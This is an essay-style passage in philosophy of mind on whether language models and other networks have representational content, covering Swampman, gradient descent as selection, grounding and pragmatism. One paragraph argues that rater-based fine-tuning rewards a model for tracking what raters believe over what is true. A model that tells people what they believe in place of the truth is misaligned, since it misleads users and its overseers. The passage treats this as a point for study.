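In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but neither evolution nor learning shaped its brain. Theories that base content on history therefore imply that its states are not about anything, at least at first. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result".

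In an artificial version of this case, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the settings of the trained Othello network. The two networks would respond identically to every probe, ablation and edit, so if only the trained network represents the board, no experiment on the networks themselves could reveal the difference. An ordinary copy of the trained network is different, because its settings result from the original's training.

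Defenders of history-based theories, including Millikan and Neander, reply that they are explaining real organisms, so a fictitious one like Swampman is irrelevant. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this reply fails because the underlying objection does not depend on a fictitious creature. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman starts without settled contents but thinks it can acquire them by interacting with the world and learning from feedback.

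Real networks do have a history. Most learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces error. Take a model with a single setting, w, that multiplies its input by w. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared error is (2w − 6)². A typical rule is

new w = w − 0.05 × 4(2w − 6)

where 4(2w − 6) is the rate at which the error changes with w. Starting from 1, w moves to 1.8, then 2.28, then about 2.57, and approaches 3 in ever smaller steps. It ends up near 3 because that value gives the right answer.

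*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training a network to artificial selection, which could give internal states functions, but notes the crucial difference that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes settings in a direction that reduces error. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent as selection, though not as natural selection.

For a theory in which learning can give internal states functions, it matters little whether the changes it makes are random. The sea slug's nervous system did not learn by trying out random connections and discarding the bad ones. Anyone who agrees with Dretske that training gives a rat's brain states functions therefore has no reason to exclude an artificial network because its changes were not random.

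Identifying a state's function is harder. Biologists have to separate what a trait was selected for from its side effects, and networks pose a similar problem because they contain information that their training task did not require. Harding adds that language models may be trained in stages. BERT first learns to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence follows another, and may later learn to judge grammar. A state that tracks nouns could therefore have formed in the first stage and acquired its present use in the last. Models also learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and Harding thinks it unclear whether this kind of learning gives states functions. These are problems in applying a theory of function. Such a theory can allow for several stages of training, but the theories developed for animals do not yet explain how.

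### Is a language model's state about the world or about text?

Words in a book have derived content, which depends on readers and social conventions. Original content would belong to a state whether or not anyone interpreted it. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have original content, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

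In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish a representation's connection to the thing it represents from its connections to other words, to sensation and movement, to what speakers share and to a stock of knowledge. They think only the connection to the thing itself, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem. It requires that the state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

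Language models can meet the first requirement indirectly, through texts by people who have seen dogs and rainstorms. Most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only second-hand. For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly appeal to fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, what the training selected for depends on how the world is.

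Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that this connection to the world belongs to the people who rate the answers. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry whether or not anyone judges its performance, whereas a chatbot's answer succeeds if a rater approves of it.

The objection is partly right. If raters approve an answer whenever it matches what they believe, and they are right about 95 questions in 100, a model whose internal state tracks the truth will win approval on 95 of them, while one whose state tracks the raters' beliefs will win it on all 100. Training therefore favours tracking belief where belief and truth differ, so fine-tuning by raters does not settle whether a state represents "true" or "what people think is true". Training avoids this weakness when, for example, a computer marks a model's program by running it, because success then depends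 on whether the program works.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Their best case is a network trained on Othello moves, because tracking the board helps it predict the next move. But the list of moves completely determines the board, so a critic can describe the network's state as recording a complicated fact about the list, and no experiment on the network will favour one description over the other. The colour experiment is similarly inconclusive, because a model could have learned the relations among colour names. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent text or the wider world.

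A version of this problem also arises for animals. When light reflected from a fly forms a pattern on a frog's retina, the firing of a fibre in the optic nerve carries information about both the pattern and the fly. Theories that tie content to success imply that the firing represents the fly, because the frog gets food by catching the fly. A model that has learned only to predict text succeeds by getting the text right, so the same theories will often imply that its internal states represent text rather than the things the text describes.

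It should also give different answers for different networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a camera or a robot body to a language model does not by itself make the model's states refer to the world. They contrast this with recent systems such as Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, body positions and actions together. If training preserves a state because it helps a robot pick up a cup, the cup is much more plausibly part of that state's content. They also allow that networks may represent features of the world for which humans have no concept. If so, labels such as "desperation" or "board" might be only the closest available translations of what a network represents.

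### Does a representing system need something at stake?

Some philosophers and scientists think it matters that nothing bad happens to a chatbot when it gives a wrong answer. According to Sprevak and Fallon, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell wants researchers to identify relations that are meaningful for the organism, such as being good or bad for its survival, instead of matching neural spikes to contents. On a view like this, a frog's signal can be mistaken because the frog has to eat.

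Requiring that a system have needs would also help limit how many things count as having representations. Wojciech Kryszak, replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a device that might keep an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. Ramsey would exclude many such devices because their states only pass on an effect. A theorist who accepts his job description challenge can therefore avoid attributing representations to every controller without appealing to needs.

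The argument from needs conflates the source of a standard with whoever benefits from meeting it. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, which mainly benefits farmers. If a state in a dog's brain tracks a sheep's position, its content is not merely derived just because a farmer wanted the dog to have that state. Sheepdogs also have needs of their own, so the example shows only that human selection does not rule out original content, not that a system without needs could have it. Theories of function such as Shea's already allow training to set the standard. Requiring needs as well would change these theories, and supporters of that requirement have to explain why success by some other standard is not enough.

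Having a representation is also different from having a feeling. The "desperate" vector in Claude affects what the model writes and may well represent desperation. But a novelist can use the concept of desperation to write a convincing scene while feeling calm, and Claude's emotion vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious. Evidence that an emotion concept causes behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the system feels anything.

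### Persistent activity and attention

Brains and language models also hold on to information differently. Poldrack mentions cells in the prefrontal cortex whose firing reflects an animal's intention to make an eye movement after a delay. Transformers keep the activations they computed for each earlier token and consult them when needed. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and takes a weighted average:

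weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

With scores of 2, 0 and 0, about 79% of what the head copies comes from the first token and about 11% from each of the other two. The earlier tokens' activations are still there, so no signal has to persist from one token to the next.

This may explain why the emotion study found no lasting emotional state. Brains do not rely entirely on continuous firing either. In the fear experiments on mice, cells that had been active in one box could later revive a memory. In both cases, the vehicle can be a stored condition that has effects only when it is retrieved.

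How a system stores representations affects where experimenters should look for them, but the tests for information, use and error don't require continuous activity. Sprevak and Fallon report that Fintan Mallory wants to be a pluralist even within language models, where neurons, patterns of activity and regions of activation space might all be vehicles of representation. Colin Klein thinks language models can represent complex structures even though their formats are much simpler than ours.

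It is harder to tell where a representing system ends in an AI agent than in an animal, whose body usually marks the boundary. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an agent may combine several models with external memory and tools, and ask whether representational contents belong to the model, a planning module or the whole system. If a model writes a false address in a file and reads it back later, it is unclear whether the file is one of the agent's own representations or more like a person's notebook.

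John Searle held that brains produce original content through their biology and that running a program cannot do the same, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. If he was right, no single account fits both brains and artificial networks. But his view needs some biological property that explains why a neuron's firing is about something when an activation with the same role in an artificial network is not, and Searle did not identify one.

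### Better access to networks

Researchers can record and change every activation in a network, but only a small part of the activity in a brain. For a realist, this difference affects only what we know, because a rat's brain state has whatever content it has even if nobody can ever isolate it.

A pragmatist may not be able to fully separate whether a state is a representation from whether scientists can find and change it. Cao counts activity as a representation only if scientists can find it again and change it with the predicted effects. If that means what they can do today, a state could count as a representation in a network while a similar state in a brain did not, only because the tools for studying brains are worse. Cao could avoid this by appealing to what scientists could do in principle, but then what counts as a representation would no longer depend on what they can do today.

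Control over a network's training history may prove more useful than access to its activations. Developers can retrain a network with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs with flies that are not dark. To find out whether a state represents "true" or "what people think is true", developers could fine-tune two copies of a model, one with well-informed raters and one with raters who share certain false beliefs, and then test both on common misconceptions that had not come up in training. If the corresponding state in the second copy responded to these misconceptions as it does to true statements, but the state in the first copy did not, the raters' beliefs would have shaped what the state tracks.

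### Four combinations

Realism and pragmatism can each apply to both animals and artificial networks, or realism can apply to animals alone. Representation may also come in degrees. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes work by Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who set out requirements for an internal state of a language model to count as a belief. Yetman lists them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets these requirements, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

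| Combination | Who holds it | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism for both | Coelho Mollo and Millière; Poldrack | A state that fits facts about text and facts about the world equally well |
| Pragmatism for both | Egan, whose account covers any device that computes | The investigator's own thoughts |
| Realism for animals only | Searle | A robot that learns from the results of its own actions |
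| A graded view | Herrmann and Levinstein, on belief | Systems that do well on different requirements |

A realist about representations in both animals and artificial networks can answer the hardest case by accepting that some states have no single content, as Shea does for the frog. This is a small concession if it applies to a few states, but if it applied to most of what a language model represents, the realist would have little left to defend.

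Pragmatism avoids that problem because it lets an investigator choose "board" or "list of moves" as the content, depending on their purpose. But an investigator who makes that choice already has thoughts about the network and the purpose. If those thoughts also got their content from an investigator's purposes, we would need another investigator, and so on. Egan's view that a scientific explanation of thinking need not mention content would stop the regress, but it leaves the content of the investigator's thoughts unexplained.

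Cojocariu comes close to realism for animals only, but holds that a cat stalking a mouse is in direct contact with the world and has no representational content, because content comes with language. Anyone who does attribute content to the cat but denies it to every machine has to explain what is missing from a robot that learns by trial and error to track and catch a moving object. They could answer that the robot lacks hunger, but they would then have to say whether a robot that learned to find its charger before its battery ran out had the right kind of need.

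A graded view handles such borderline cases more easily, but it needs a way to combine the grades. A bee's record of its way home guides its flight directly and may contribute to little else, while a language model's state might bear on thousands of topics but fail when someone rephrases the question. It is not obvious how to weigh reliable use against breadth. Grading also does not settle whether the frog's internal state represents "fly" or "food", because both could meet every requirement equally well.
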